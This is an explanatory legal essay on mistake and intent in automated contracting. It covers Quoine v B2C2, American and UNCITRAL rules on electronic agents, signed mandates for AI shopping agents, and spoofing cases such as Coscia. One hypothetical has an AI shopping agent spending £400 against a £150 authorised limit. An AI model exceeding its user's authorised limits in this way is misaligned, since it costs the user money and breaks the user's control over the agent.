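Mance also proposed a way to reconcile constructive knowledge and unconscionable conduct, the two requirements of Singapore's equitable route. If the only unconscionable conduct were knowingly keeping the other party unaware of the mistake, anyone who behaved unconscionably would already have actual knowledge, and the constructive knowledge requirement would be redundant. He concluded that conduct after discovering the mistake must be able to count. On this view, it can be unconscionable to insist on a bargain once one knows that it came from a mistake, even if one did nothing wrong in making it.

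Mance found support in a Canadian judge's example of a typist who leaves out a clause both parties had agreed to. The judge said it would be a kind of fraud in equity for the party who benefits to reply "Well, too bad" and point to the document. Mance also relied on his own English judgment in *McDonald v Coys of Kensington* (2004), where the buyer of a car had received its valuable registration number, TAC 1, through the vendor's mistake. The buyer had done nothing wrong in receiving it, but he knew he had not bargained or paid for it, and he could easily have given it back. He chose to keep it and had to pay its value.

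The car buyer had no contract for the number, and the parties in the typing example had already agreed the missing clause. B2C2, by contrast, had a contract for the bitcoin at a price its program had offered. The majority held that a benefit received under a valid contract is not unjust enrichment, and Mance agreed that no separate claim of that kind was available. Keeping the bitcoin could therefore be unconscionable only if something else made the contract open to challenge. Mance thought the mistake made it so, and he used unconscionability to limit when a court should act on the mistake. His position is coherent, but it means the argument cannot rest on the size of the windfall alone.

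Mance also did not think that Quoine's carelessness should bar relief. Most unilateral mistakes involve some fault, if only a failure to notice how one's words will look to others. He asked whether Quoine's errors were bad enough to justify letting the trades stand. Cancelling them would simply give B2C2 its ETH back, while letting them stand would cost either Quoine or its two customers perhaps millions of dollars. He had no doubt that the balance favoured cancellation.

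Mance said less about the effect on exchanges. An exchange that expects a court to undo the worst results of its outages has less reason to turn on its error notifications. The majority's rule instead gives trading firms little reason to choose a sensible fallback price if they can keep whatever an absurd one brings in.

### No last look

The majority's best argument against Mance was that the firms had chosen to trade without a right of review. A court that intervened because the price was unreasonable would give them a "last look" they had not bargained for. Like Thorley, the majority also dismissed the imaginary meeting on the trading floor as artificial. One can make a similar complaint about a trader who knows what nobody knew that night.

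Mance replied that his test did not involve guessing how people might have negotiated. The distinction is fair, because a court can ask whether anything other than a breakdown explained a price of 10 BTC even though nobody can say what price Pulsar and B2C2 would have agreed face to face. Nobody in the case suggested another explanation. Mance thought it more artificial to judge the contracts by what Boonen had believed months earlier than by the circumstances in which they were made.

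He accepted that the parties could have dealt with such errors in their terms, but the same is true of many situations in which courts give relief for mistake, misrepresentation or duress. For him, the issue was whether the parties should be taken to have accepted the risk of a breakdown like this one. The evidence on that is mixed. The exchange's terms described filled orders as irreversible, and its software closed margin traders' positions with orders that had no price limit. But Thorley had found that the traders assumed the exchange would work properly or have safeguards to stop trading if it did not.

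The dissent reflects a disagreement about how much certainty commerce needs. Mance quoted the judge Lord Mansfield on both sides. Mansfield wrote in 1768 that judges should aim "to do substantial justice", and in 1774 that certainty should be the great object in mercantile dealings. The majority's rule protects a firm that trades honestly from having its profits examined afterwards, but it gives the losing firm less certainty. That firm cannot tell from the trade whether it will stand, because the answer depends on what the other side's programmer was thinking, possibly years before, and it may take a trial to find out.

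### A cut cable and a hacked link

Mance pointed out that the same trades could have happened without any fault by Quoine. A digger might have cut the cable that brought in outside prices, or a hacker might have disconnected the link. He thought courts should be able to grant relief in these cases, and under his test they could, because a reasonable trader who knew the facts would recognise the breakdown whatever had caused it.

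Under the programmer test, neither change would help the buyers. Boonen's knowledge in 2016 would be the same, and unless B2C2 learned of the failure before midnight and left its software running to profit from it, the trades would stand. In the actual case the buyers might have had a complaint against Quoine. A stranger's hack could leave them with nobody worth suing, especially as Quoine's terms disclaimed responsibility for losses from using the exchange. Mance's position is strongest here, since B2C2 would keep an enormous unearned profit at the expense of buyers who had not been careless.

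His test is harder to apply to less extreme prices, such as the 0.05 to 1 BTC at which other traders sold that night. A price of 0.05 BTC was only a quarter above the market and would not have startled anyone, while 1 BTC was 25 times the market price. If the imaginary trader knows that Quoine's price feed has failed, he may attribute all these purchases to the breakdown. If he knows only the price and the state of other markets, he will start to notice an error at some price between those two. Mance did not have to decide exactly how much the trader knows, because it made no difference at 250 times the market price.

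The test also assumes a breakdown. Dhanoa (2021), in *Making Mistakes with Machines*, describes the "flash crash" of May 2010, when the Dow Jones share index fell by nine per cent within minutes. An investment fund's program had been selling heavily, and high-frequency trading programs first bought what it sold, then began selling aggressively too. Dhanoa uses the episode to show that programs can cause great damage while following their code. A trader who knew all this might think some of the resulting prices absurd, but would struggle to identify the kind of breakdown Mance had in mind.

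The programmer test therefore works well against a trap set in advance, and leaves honest firms alone. It does not help the victim of an obvious breakdown if the other side's programmer had not planned a trap. The reasonable-trader test helps that victim without requiring proof of what anyone was thinking, but firms cannot be sure how strange a trade must look, or how soon someone must complain, for a court to undo it.

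### Where the commentators stand

In *Rethinking mistake in the age of algorithms*, Ooi and Soh (2020) favour Mance's approach as a possible solution for software errors of which perhaps nobody had actual or constructive knowledge. Clifford Chance is also "inclined to agree" with him, and thinks courts could develop the principle in the car registration case to cover computer actions that any human would recognise as plainly wrong. The firm's criticism of the majority is less reliable. The majority held that a contract formed when one algorithm accepted the other's offer, but the firm reads them as holding that the contracts were made when the programs were set in motion.

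Dhanoa thinks Quoine deserved to lose but that the courts were wrong to consider only the programmer's knowledge and intentions. He suggests first asking whether the party using the program assumed the risk of what it might do, a question taken from the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American law. This gets closer to the judges' real disagreement than asking who knew what. It would not settle the matter without better evidence of which risks traders believe they are taking when they leave a program running.

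Other writers are harder to place on one side. In *Mistakes in Algorithmic Trading of Cryptocurrencies*, a *Modern Law Review* note, Loke (2020) asks how courts should adapt the knowledge requirement when the traders' minds were not engaged at the moment of contract. He attributes the purchase to a programming error, while the majority insisted that both trading programs had done exactly what they were programmed to do. Fu contrasts the majority's focus on reprehensible conduct with Mance's focus on how obvious the error was.

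Brownsword and DiMatteo (2025), in *Contract Law and Technological Disruption*, critique the case at length. They argue that a party's reliance on technology does not in itself justify departing from long-standing principles of contract law, which they consider broad and flexible enough to cope. Zhai, in *Autonomous systems*, similarly sees no need for a special legal regime when an AI system produces an unexpected contract. This reasoning supports Mance's complaint that the programmer test ignores market circumstances merely because computers were involved. It gives less support to his remedy, since he acknowledged that the law needed "to fashion an appropriate principle" for the new situation. The majority also claimed continuity with existing law, and said that any fundamental redesign might be better left to the legislature.

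In England, the Law Commission seems closer to the majority. In a 2022 note on the Commission's advice to the government, the barrister Jack Castle reads it as recommending that judges assess the programmer's knowledge and treat constructive knowledge of a mistake about a term as sufficient. Castle notes that even this would broaden English law. Mance's approach would require a larger change, because English courts may have no equitable power to set a contract aside for unilateral mistake. The car registration principle that Clifford Chance prefers might not avoid this difficulty, since a valid contract normally defeats a claim to recover what was paid under it.

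## Rules and contract terms that bind the user whatever anyone knew

Both tests in *Quoine* depend on what somebody knew or would have seen. Legislators have mostly treated a program's output as the act of whoever used the program, so that knowledge matters only under a narrow exception or the general law of mistake. Under this approach, a firm that leaves its software trading overnight must honour the trades, much as the insurers in the *Software Solutions Partners* case had to honour policies they had never seen.

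### Electronic agents in American law

The main American text is the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model statute for the states. According to the law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, the District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted it. The Act calls a program that acts without a person reviewing each step an "electronic agent". The drafters' comments describe such a program as a tool of the person who uses it, and the term does not make it an agent in the legal sense.

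Under section 14, as worded in Minnesota Statutes' *Automated Transactions*, two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions or the terms they reached. A person can also contract with an electronic agent, for example by clicking a button that he knows, or has reason to know, will complete the purchase. The section's only knowledge requirement for forming a contract applies to that person. The law that would otherwise govern the contract determines its terms.

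The drafters add in their comments that the necessary intention comes from the programming and use of the machine. This resembles Thorley's reasoning in *Quoine*, but the drafters made the point only to explain why a contract exists. They did not make the programmer's knowledge decisive when one side is mistaken. In 1999 they also foresaw that artificial intelligence might produce programs that learn from experience and rewrite their own instructions, and they left the courts to interpret the definition of an electronic agent with such programs in mind.

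Congress passed a matching federal rule in the E-SIGN Act of 2000. A contract cannot lose its legal effect solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, so long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". E-SIGN does not define when an action is attributable. Section 9 of the Uniform Act attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act, and the drafters' examples include an order from a computer that a business has programmed to restock its inventory. Attribution is harder to decide when a program orders something its user would never have wanted.

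Section 10 of the Uniform Act, which covers errors, mainly protects human beings. An individual who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's electronic agent can escape the result if the program gave him no chance to prevent or correct the mistake, as when a shopper types 100 instead of 10 on a site with no confirmation page. Once he learns of the error, he must promptly tell the other side and take reasonable steps to return the goods, and he must not have benefited from them. The rule applies whether or not the seller knew of the mistake. The seller cannot exclude the rule by contract, but can easily avoid it by adding a confirmation page.

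Section 10 covers only an individual's error in dealing with *another* person's agent, so it would not have helped the losing side in either the printer case or *Quoine*. The printer dealer made its mistake in its own system, and in *Quoine* nobody at Pulsar typed anything. A person whose AI agent orders the wrong goods is probably unprotected too, because either the program made the error or the person made it when instructing his own agent.

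Another part of section 10 covers transmission errors where the parties had agreed on a security procedure to catch them. If one party followed the procedure and the other would have found the error by following it too, but didn't, the party who followed it can avoid the mistaken record. Errors that section 10 doesn't cover fall under the parties' contract and other law, including the law of mistake. For two trading programs with no agreed procedure, the Act therefore settles that a contract exists, but the parties must still argue about what somebody knew. E-SIGN has no error rule.

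### The Model Law on Automated Contracting

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL), which drafts commercial laws for countries to adopt, approved its Model Law on Automated Contracting on 11 July 2024. The text binds nobody until a legislature enacts it. It covers both deterministic systems and those whose output nobody can predict exactly. UNCITRAL deliberately avoided the word "autonomous" because it might imply that a system has a will of its own.

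Under article 5, a court cannot refuse to enforce a contract solely because no human reviewed the steps a system took to form it. Article 7 attributes each action to a person under whatever procedure the parties have agreed on. If they have not agreed on one, the action is attributed to the person who used the system for that purpose, and that person cannot deny that attribution merely because the outcome was unexpected.

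When a platform runs the software, it can be hard to tell who "uses" it. In the guide published with the Model Law, UNCITRAL (2025) explains that the aim is to find the person with the strongest link to the action. Relevant facts include who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who gained from what it did. The person need not have known about the individual operations, and the court does not examine their state of mind.

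Article 7 leaves open who finally bears the loss. A firm that must honour its program's trade can still sue the program's supplier or rely on the law of mistake. Article 10 prevents a party from excusing a breach of the law solely because it used an automated system. Some statutes similarly bar defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy for harm.

For a time the drafters meant to go further and address knowledge directly. In 2023 they considered a principle on how to establish a party's state of mind when a system acts without human review. Under the suggested principle, a court could determine this from the system's design, including its programming, and from the circumstances in which someone put it into operation. This would have been close to the *Quoine* majority's approach, with more attention to the decision to deploy the system.

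The principle became draft article 7, which the Commission deleted in July 2024. The main objections recorded in the session report (UNCITRAL 2024) were that the draft's guidance would be relevant only in some cases, and that the parties to a contract would seldom have information about a system's design, particularly if somebody else operated it. Delegates preferred to let courts decide which facts mattered. The second objection also applies to the programmer test. Quoine could cross-examine Boonen, but a trader whose opponent rents its software may have no comparable witness.

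### When a party cannot rely on an unexpected action

Knowledge returns in article 8, which covers actions that the user of a system did not expect. It prevents the other party from relying on such an action if two conditions are met, considering all the circumstances:

- The party to whom the action is attributed "could not reasonably have expected" it.
- The other party knew, or "could reasonably be expected to have known", that the first party did not expect it.

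Under the first condition, the court asks what the party whose system acted could reasonably have expected at the time, not what it actually expected. The second condition concerns the party who wants to keep the benefit, and either actual or constructive knowledge is enough. Both conditions must hold, so a firm whose software acts bizarrely remains bound if the other side had no reason to realise that the action was unintended.

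During the drafting, delegates described an action as unexpected if the party, had it known of the action from the start, would have refused the contract or accepted it only on fundamentally different terms. The article covers programming errors, interference by outsiders, and systems that work as designed but produce surprising results. It does not cover a human's typing error, which UNCITRAL had already dealt with in a 2005 convention.

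A country can adopt the Model Law without Article 8, and where a country does adopt the article, the parties can agree to something else. According to the session report, some delegates thought the article unworkable and wanted it deleted because it might upset basic principles of contract law. They also doubted that it would add much for businesses, which ordinarily deal with unexpected actions in their own agreements. Others thought it would give people more confidence in automated systems. The Commission kept it as an option, in square brackets, because various countries did not accept its principle. The report also traces that principle to Mance's dissent in *Quoine*, four years before the Model Law.

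### Applying article 8 to the Quoine trades

B2C2 wanted to keep the benefit of purchases that the exchange's software had made for Pulsar and Tomita. Under the Model Law, a court would first have to decide whose purchases these were. Quoine had deployed the software and controlled its settings, but the purchases were meant to repay the traders' loans, and the exchange's terms treated trades as contracts between its customers. The court would probably attribute the purchases to the two traders, as the Singapore judges in effect did.

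The traders could reasonably have expected the exchange to close their positions if their collateral ran short. Whether they could have expected it to pay 250 times the market price depends on how broadly one describes the action. The delegates' explanation supports the narrower description, because no trader would have agreed to buy at 10 BTC had he known the price. B2C2 could reply that the terms guaranteed no price, and that anyone trading on borrowed funds should expect forced purchases in a thin market to be expensive. That argument might succeed for the purchases at 0.05 BTC, but hardly for those at 10 BTC.

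The second condition is more difficult. Nobody at B2C2 knew of the traders' expectations that night, so the dispute would be about what B2C2 could reasonably be expected to have known. UNCITRAL's guide refers to a reasonable person "in the same situation". If that situation includes having no one awake and no alarm set, a reasonable person might have known nothing, and the trades would stand. If the reasonable person instead knew the price, he would have realised at once that no buyer intended it. The article's origin in the dissent supports the second reading, but its wording does not require it. Thorley's reasonable person, who stood in Boonen's exact position, fits the first reading better.

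On the second reading, Pulsar and Tomita would have had a good case. Article 8 applies to any unexpected action, so they would not have needed to show a mistake about a term of the contract, the requirement on which the common-law defence failed in *Quoine*. They also would not have needed to show that B2C2 had behaved unconscionably. The affected parties in Mance's examples of the cut cable and the hacked link would have a good case too, because the article covers technical faults and outside interference.

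Quoine would still have needed some way to rely on its customers' rights, because the article protects the parties to a contract and Quoine was not a party to these trades. The article also does not protect outsiders who had bought some of the bitcoin from B2C2 in the meantime, so a court would have to find that protection in other law.

The claim could also have failed because the parties were free to agree for themselves who bears the risk. Every user of the exchange had accepted Quoine's terms, one of which made filled orders irreversible. UNCITRAL treats platform rules that both sides have accepted as a way of making such an agreement.

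### The clause that bound Quoine and the clause that did not

Under the irreversibility clause, the exchange notified the user once it had filled an order, and "such an action is irreversible". Quoine argued that this stopped its customers from reversing trades but did not restrict Quoine as the exchange's operator. The Singapore Court of Appeal rejected this because the wording drew no such distinction and the sentences on either side of it plainly concerned Quoine's own position. The court also rejected Quoine's argument for an implied term allowing it to reverse trades made at abnormal prices because of a technical failure. Singapore courts imply a term only where the parties have left a gap, and this clause dealt with reversal expressly.

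Reading the clause as depriving traders of every legal ground for undoing a contract would be a further step. After finding that Quoine had no contractual right to cancel, the judges still considered whether the trades were void or voidable for mistake. If a country enacted article 8, its courts would have to decide whether "irreversible" only describes how the exchange handles orders or also makes each trader accept the risk of what the software does. An exchange that wants the second result would be wise to state it explicitly.

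Quoine thought it had a clause that let it cancel the trades. On 22 March 2017, four weeks before they took place, it had posted a risk disclosure statement on its website. Under the heading "System Risks", it warned that the system might produce "an aberrant value" for a price, and that Quoine might cancel a transaction based on such a value.

The clause never became part of the contract. Under its terms, Quoine could make changes "with or without providing notice", and users were to keep themselves up to date. But the judges held that users needed a reasonable way to know that the terms had changed, and how, so that they could decide whether to keep using the exchange. Quoine had only uploaded the statement containing the clause. A user who found it would have taken it for a summary of risks, and would have had no indication that he should read it together with the main agreement.

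Better notice would not have helped Quoine, because the judges also held that the clause did not cover these trades. It covered cases where a fault made the system produce a value the user had not intended, but both programs had worked as written. The judges did not think the clause could let Quoine check other people's trades for reasonableness and cancel any it found excessive, as Quoine's interpretation would have allowed.

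Their reading is persuasive for this clause because the surrounding text concerned orders that customers could not place properly. It does not prevent exchanges from reserving a power to cancel trades at extreme prices. UNCITRAL's guide mentions platform rules that reverse erroneous transactions as something article 8 leaves intact. But if the power depends on the exchange's opinion, customers may suspect that the exchange will use it to protect whoever complains most forcefully, particularly when the exchange caused the problem.

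### Cancelling trades by number

Stock exchanges reduce that discretion by publishing thresholds. Under Nasdaq's Rule 11890, as amended in 2022, the exchange compares a disputed price with a reference price, usually the last sale before the trade. The standard thresholds depend on the share's reference price:

| Reference price | Regular trading hours | Before or after regular hours |
|---|---|---|
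| Up to $25 | 10% | 20% |
| Above $25, up to $50 | 5% | 10% |
| Above $50 | 3% | 6% |

A trader must normally request a review within 30 minutes of the trade, although exchange officials can act on their own initiative. The rule has special provisions for events that affect many shares at once. Separate price bands block most extreme trades during regular hours, so the 2022 amendments limited review mainly to trades that the bands do not cover or fail to stop.

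What either trader or the programmer knew doesn't matter under such a rule. The rule is also much stricter than Mance's test, since even a sale of ETH at 0.05 BTC, a quarter above the market price, would exceed every threshold in the table. The short deadline protects firms that have made further trades relying on the first. That deadline would have been a problem for the traders in *Quoine*, because Quoine learned of the trades only the next day.

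Businesses that deal with each other outside an exchange can write their own rules. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) offer draft clauses for this purpose in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, which they are preparing with UNCITRAL for the European Law Institute, a body that proposes legal reforms. The institute has not adopted the May 2026 working draft.

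The draft first makes each party responsible for what its system does, then offers four ways to exclude unexpected outcomes. Under the simplest, the party is not bound by them. Another lets the party object promptly and ask the other side to agree that the action should not count, which gives little protection if the other side has made a large profit. The remaining two require a party that doesn't want to be bound to give prompt notice. One of these also lets the party choose to keep an unexpected outcome, and the other makes clear that a party who stays silent is bound.

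None of the four depends on what the other party knew. They are therefore simpler than article 8 and more generous to the user of a faulty system, because an innocent counterparty can lose a trade it had no reason to question. The option to keep an unexpected outcome is especially generous, since a firm could accept its program's lucky errors and reject the costly ones. Only the requirement of prompt notice would stop the firm from waiting to see how the market moved.

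The outcome also depends on how the parties define "unexpected". One of the draft's definitions covers actions outside the parameters or purposes stated in the contract. The forced purchases in *Quoine* would probably not qualify, because the exchange had promised to fill orders at the best available price and did so. They probably would qualify under another definition, which covers actions the parties could not reasonably have expected. A third covers actions outside limits set by the user, which does not help traders like Pulsar if the platform does not let them set a maximum price.

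### Signed instructions for shopping agents

A buyer can record a maximum price, among other things, when an AI agent shops for him. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, published in September 2025, is a set of technical rules for such purchases. It uses "mandates", which are cryptographically signed digital documents. Anyone with the signer's public key can check that the matching private key produced the signature and that nobody has altered the document since.

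If the buyer is present when the purchase is completed, the process resembles an ordinary checkout. The seller signs a cart that lists the goods and the price, and the buyer approves and signs it before payment. If the buyer wants the agent to act later, for example when concert tickets go on sale, he signs an intent mandate in advance. In the September 2025 version, this mandate describes in ordinary language what he wants and includes an expiry time. It can also name acceptable sellers or particular products and require that the purchase be refundable. A further mandate shows the payment network that an agent was involved and whether the buyer was present.

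These records are good evidence of what the buyer authorised. Suppose a buyer authorises an agent to spend up to £150 on waterproof boots and it spends £400. The intent mandate shows the limit and the cart shows the price, so nobody needs to examine how the agent works to see that it overspent. If the buyer signed the £400 cart himself, he will find it hard to deny that he agreed to it.

The signed records prove much less if the agent buys the wrong thing within the recorded limits. A buyer might ask for boots in his usual size, which is a British 9, and the agent might order an American 9. In the September 2025 version, the shopping agent writes the description and the buyer confirms it. If the agent wrote "size 9", the signature proves that the buyer approved those words, but not that they matched his request or that he noticed the ambiguity. It also doesn't show why the agent chose one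 pair over another. Finding that out would require the earlier conversation and the agent's own logs, which may be held by the company that runs it. A valid signature also doesn't rule out that someone else was using the buyer's device.

The mandate does not determine who bears the loss either. Under the rules on attribution, the buyer is probably bound to the seller even if he has a complaint against the agent's provider. But the record may affect what the seller can be taken to know. A seller whose system receives the £150 limit and still accepts a £400 order has evidence of the mistake in its own files, and would struggle to argue under article 8 that it could not reasonably have known. The seller of the American boots received only a request for size 9 and has nothing in its records to suggest a mistake.

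## Proving intent from the design of a trading program

A trader's knowledge can decide whether he keeps a bargain in a contract dispute, and his intent can decide whether he goes to prison for market manipulation. In an American prosecution, the jury must be sure of that intent beyond a reasonable doubt. If he traded through a program, prosecutors can use the program as evidence of intent, because somebody had to decide in advance when it would place and withdraw orders.

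### Orders meant to be cancelled

Spoofing works because traders and their programs watch the order book for signs of supply and demand. Judge Ripple (2017), in *USA v. Michael Coscia*, describes a trader who wants to buy corn futures (contracts for later delivery) at $3.00 a bushel when the market price is $3.05. The trader places a small order to buy at $3.00, then large orders to sell at $3.04, $3.03 and so on downward. Others see what looks like a glut and lower their prices. Once somebody has sold to him at $3.00, he cancels the large orders. He can then place large buy orders to push the price up, and sell.

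Congress outlawed spoofing in the commodity markets in 2010 and defined it as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". Prosecutors must prove that the trader knowingly placed the order and that, when he placed it, he intended to cancel it before anyone traded on it. They do not have to prove that he moved the price.

Traders routinely cancel orders. Coscia's lawyers pointed out that high-frequency traders, whose programs trade within fractions of a second, cancel 98% of theirs. A market maker withdraws an offer when the price moves, and a "fill-or-kill" order cancels itself unless somebody accepts it in full at once. In both cases the trader wants a trade if the conditions are right, whereas a spoofer never wants anyone to accept the large orders. Ripple considered this the fundamental difference. But the cancellations look the same either way, so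 a record of them proves little on its own.

B2C2's offer to sell ETH at 10 BTC would not have been spoofing under this definition, despite its absurd price, because Boonen hoped to profit if anyone accepted it.

### What Coscia asked for

Michael Coscia traded futures on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange and the Intercontinental Exchange. He commissioned two programs, Flash Trader and Quote Trader, from programmer Jeremiah Park and used them for about ten weeks starting in August 2011.

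In one round of copper trading, Coscia's software offered to sell five contracts at 32755 (in the exchange's notation), above the market price. It then placed large orders to buy at 32740, 32745 and 32750. The apparent demand raised the price, and Coscia sold his five contracts at 32755. The software next placed an order to buy five contracts at 32750, followed by orders to sell 184 contracts at 32770 and then 32765. The price fell, Coscia bought his five contracts back at 32750, and the software cancelled the large orders. The whole round took about two-thirds of a second. Coscia repeated the process tens of thousands of times, placed more than 450,000 large orders and made $1.4 million.

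Park testified that Coscia had asked for programs that would act "like a decoy", with large orders to "pump" the market. Park understood that Coscia wanted other firms' algorithms to react. The programs cancelled the large orders after a set time, usually within milliseconds, or sooner if somebody began to accept them or the small order had traded in full.

The second rule is the hardest to explain innocently. A trader who wants to sell 50 contracts is pleased when somebody buys the first ten, but at that point Coscia's programs withdrew the rest. The programs did not apply this rule to the small orders. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the American futures regulator, asked Coscia about this before the trial, and he answered, "That's just how it was programmed." At trial he said the difference was common sense because the small orders carried less risk. His large orders exposed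 him to as much as $50 million at times, which gave him a reason to limit them, but a trader worried about that exposure could have placed smaller orders.

Boonen had also explained odd features of his software as limits on risk, and Thorley believed him. The evidence against Coscia was much stronger, because the trading records matched what Park said Coscia had asked for:

| Exchange | Small orders filled | Large orders filled |
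|---|---|---|
| Chicago Mercantile Exchange | 35.61% | 0.08% |
| Intercontinental Exchange | about 52% | 0.5% |

The Intercontinental Exchange's compliance director, John Redman, testified that traders normally place orders of roughly one size and cancel them at one rate. Coscia was the only trader his team had examined in that period who cancelled large and small orders at completely different rates. During those two months, Coscia accounted for 96% of all cancellations in the exchange's Brent oil futures. Only 0.57% of his large orders stayed on the market for more than a second, compared with 65% of other high-frequency traders' large orders. His average order was about 16 times the size of his average trade, while the highest ratio among other traders was 2.64.

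The jury convicted Coscia of spoofing and commodities fraud, and the judge sentenced him to three years in prison. He appealed to the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, arguing that his orders were real because anyone could accept them, and people had done so thousands of times. Judge Ripple, writing for the court, replied that Coscia deceived people by creating the impression of a moving market. An order that anyone can accept can still mislead people about whether the person who placed it wants to trade.

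Coscia relied on two earlier decisions that had favored the traders. In *Radley* (2009), traders had bid high for propane but were willing and able to complete every purchase, so their bids misled nobody. In *CP Stone Fort Holdings* (2016), a judge refused to infer from later cancellations that traders had never meant to trade. Ripple distinguished both cases because neither involved a program built to create a false impression while avoiding trades on the large orders. The program's design was therefore evidence of what Coscia wanted before he placed any of the orders, which a list of cancellations could not provide.

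The court asked only whether a reasonable jury could have convicted on all the evidence. It did not hold that a program's rules can prove intent by themselves, and Ripple wrote that no single piece of evidence necessarily established spoofing. Without Park's testimony, the jury would not have heard about the decoy. It would have had the three cancellation rules, Coscia's explanation that they controlled his risk, and trading statistics that made his explanation hard to believe.

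Although Park wrote the programs and could explain what they were for, Coscia's intention was the one that counted, because Coscia placed the orders and the offence depends on the intention of whoever bids or offers. The distinction between programmer and user hardly mattered in *Quoine* because Boonen both designed the software and ran the firm. A court that applied the *Quoine* majority's programmer test literally to Coscia's software would begin with Park's state of mind, even though Park only built what Coscia asked for.

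### The programmer who built to order

Prosecutors did later charge a programmer, Jitesh Thakkar, the founder of Edge Financial Technologies. According to the Department of Justice's *United States v. Jitesh Thakkar*, they indicted him in February 2018 on one count of conspiracy to commit spoofing and two counts of spoofing. They alleged that he had helped to develop a customised program that Navinder Sarao, a London trader, used to spoof the market for futures on the S&P 500 share index. American authorities had linked Sarao to the flash crash of May 2010, and he had already pleaded guilty to wire fraud and spoofing.

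Perkins Coie's *DOJ Abandons "Secondary" Spoofing Case* (2019) reports that the judge acquitted Thakkar of conspiracy mid-trial because there was no evidence of an agreement between him and Sarao. The jury considered the two spoofing counts, on which the prosecution argued that Thakkar had aided and abetted Sarao. Perkins Coie describes the central question as whether Thakkar knew that Sarao would use the software to spoof. The jurors could not agree, with 10 of the 12 reportedly favouring acquittal, and the government decided not to retry him.

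Thakkar argued that he had never met Sarao in person and that Sarao had said only that he wanted to keep his orders at the back of the book. Exchanges commonly fill orders at the same price in the sequence they arrive, so an order at the back of the queue is visible to everyone but unlikely to trade. That is useful to a spoofer, and a programmer might have wondered why a client wanted it, but the request was much vaguer than Coscia's request for a decoy. Thakkar also had little to gain from the scheme. Perkins Coie notes that Sarao made millions of dollars from spoofing with the program, while Thakkar and his company received only the $24,000 development fee.

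The CFTC had also brought a civil case. Rosen (2020) reports that in August 2020 the parties agreed to permanently dismiss the charges against Thakkar, while his company accepted an injunction and payments totalling $72,600.

A deadlocked jury sets no precedent, and the judge evidently thought a programmer could be guilty of helping a client to spoof. But prosecutors must prove what the programmer knew about the client's plans, and a suspicious feature in the code may not be enough. They may also need the programmer as a witness. Coscia's prosecutors did not charge Park, and his testimony was among their best evidence. If a trader gives his programmer a technical specification without explaining its purpose, both are in a stronger legal position, because the programmer can truthfully say he did not know the purpose and no one but the trader can testify to it.

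### Rules that look at the effect on the market

Regulators can avoid much of this difficulty if the law defines manipulation by the impression that orders create. In *The Financial Conduct Authority v Da Vinci Invest Ltd*, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial markets, sought penalties for a tactic much like Coscia's. Three traders living in Hungary had dealt in contracts for differences, which pay out according to the change in a share's price. Whenever they ordered one, their broker's system automatically placed a matching order for the shares on the London Stock Exchange, where other traders saw it. The three traded partly for Da Vinci Invest, an English fund manager, and partly for Mineworld, a Seychelles company they owned.

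The statute in force at the time covered orders that gave, or were likely to give, a false or misleading impression of the supply, demand or price of shares. Snowden (2015), in *The Financial Conduct Authority v Da Vinci Invest Ltd*, held that the statute required no particular state of mind. Its wording referred to what a person did and how it was likely to appear to others, and the English Court of Appeal had already called the test "wholly objective" in 2010. Because the proceedings were civil, the FCA had only to show that abuse was more likely than not.

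Da Vinci Invest argued that the traders' conduct should count as its own only if the people who directed the company had ordered or known about it. Snowden rejected this argument too. A court must ask whose mind represents a company only when the rule depends on a state of mind. For this rule, it was enough that the traders had acted on the company's behalf. They had traded through accounts in its name and on its credit, and as far as the broker was concerned, any profit or loss belonged to the company.

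Snowden supported this conclusion with an argument about automated trading, although the case did not depend on it. If a company were liable only for trading that its senior managers knew about, he wrote, the managers would do best to monitor their traders and automated systems as little as possible. The majority's test in *Quoine* creates a similar incentive, but under the rule in *Da Vinci* ignorance does not prevent a finding of abuse.

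A company's state of mind can still affect the penalty. The statute protected a defendant who reasonably believed that the behaviour was not abuse, or who had taken all reasonable precautions to prevent it. For this purpose, Snowden was willing to consider the beliefs and precautions of directors as well as the traders. The FCA announced penalties of £1.46 million for Da Vinci Invest, £5 million for Mineworld and between £290,000 and £410,000 for each trader.

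The statute implemented an EU directive of 2003, which the Market Abuse Regulation replaced in 2016. Article 12 of the regulation also covers orders that give, or are likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price, and it expressly includes algorithmic trading. This definition does not require intent, but it has an exception for people who can show that they had legitimate reasons and followed an accepted market practice. By contrast, a person who spreads false information about a security is liable under the article only if he knew, or ought to have known, that it was false. A separate EU directive requires member states to make serious market manipulation a crime when it is intentional.

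In practice, intention still matters even where the definition leaves it out. The law firm Debevoise (2021) describes an FCA decision against a trader named Abbattista. He argued, much as Coscia had, that he had been prepared to trade on his orders because other people could have accepted them. The FCA inferred from the size and price of the orders, and from how quickly he cancelled them, that he had not intended to trade. It treated the lack of a genuine intention to trade as a key factor in manipulation.

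A large order to buy creates the same impression of demand whether or not the buyer is sincere. The impression is false if he never meant to buy, but not if he meant to when he placed the order and changed his mind a second later. The description of layering that Snowden adopted also depends on intent, since it refers to large orders placed "without a genuine intention" that anyone will execute them. A regulator applying an effects-based rule does not have to prove intent as a separate element, but it may have to address intent to explain why the signal was false.

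The 2003 regime partly avoided this problem by listing warning signs that regulators had to take into account. They included orders that changed the best price on the book and were cancelled before anyone traded on them, and bursts of trading that briefly moved a price. An investigator can measure these from exchange records without knowing who designed the software or why. The signs did not automatically prove manipulation, but they would be just as visible if a system had learned the tactic without being told to.

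### Can anyone deceive a trading program?

Coscia aimed his decoys at other firms' algorithms, and the Seventh Circuit readily treated this as fraud. Employees of those firms testified that the large orders had misled their programs. One firm lost $480 in 400 milliseconds and another lost $10,000 in an hour. The firms had built their programs to respond to supply and demand. By giving those programs a false picture of both, Coscia deceived the people who relied on them.

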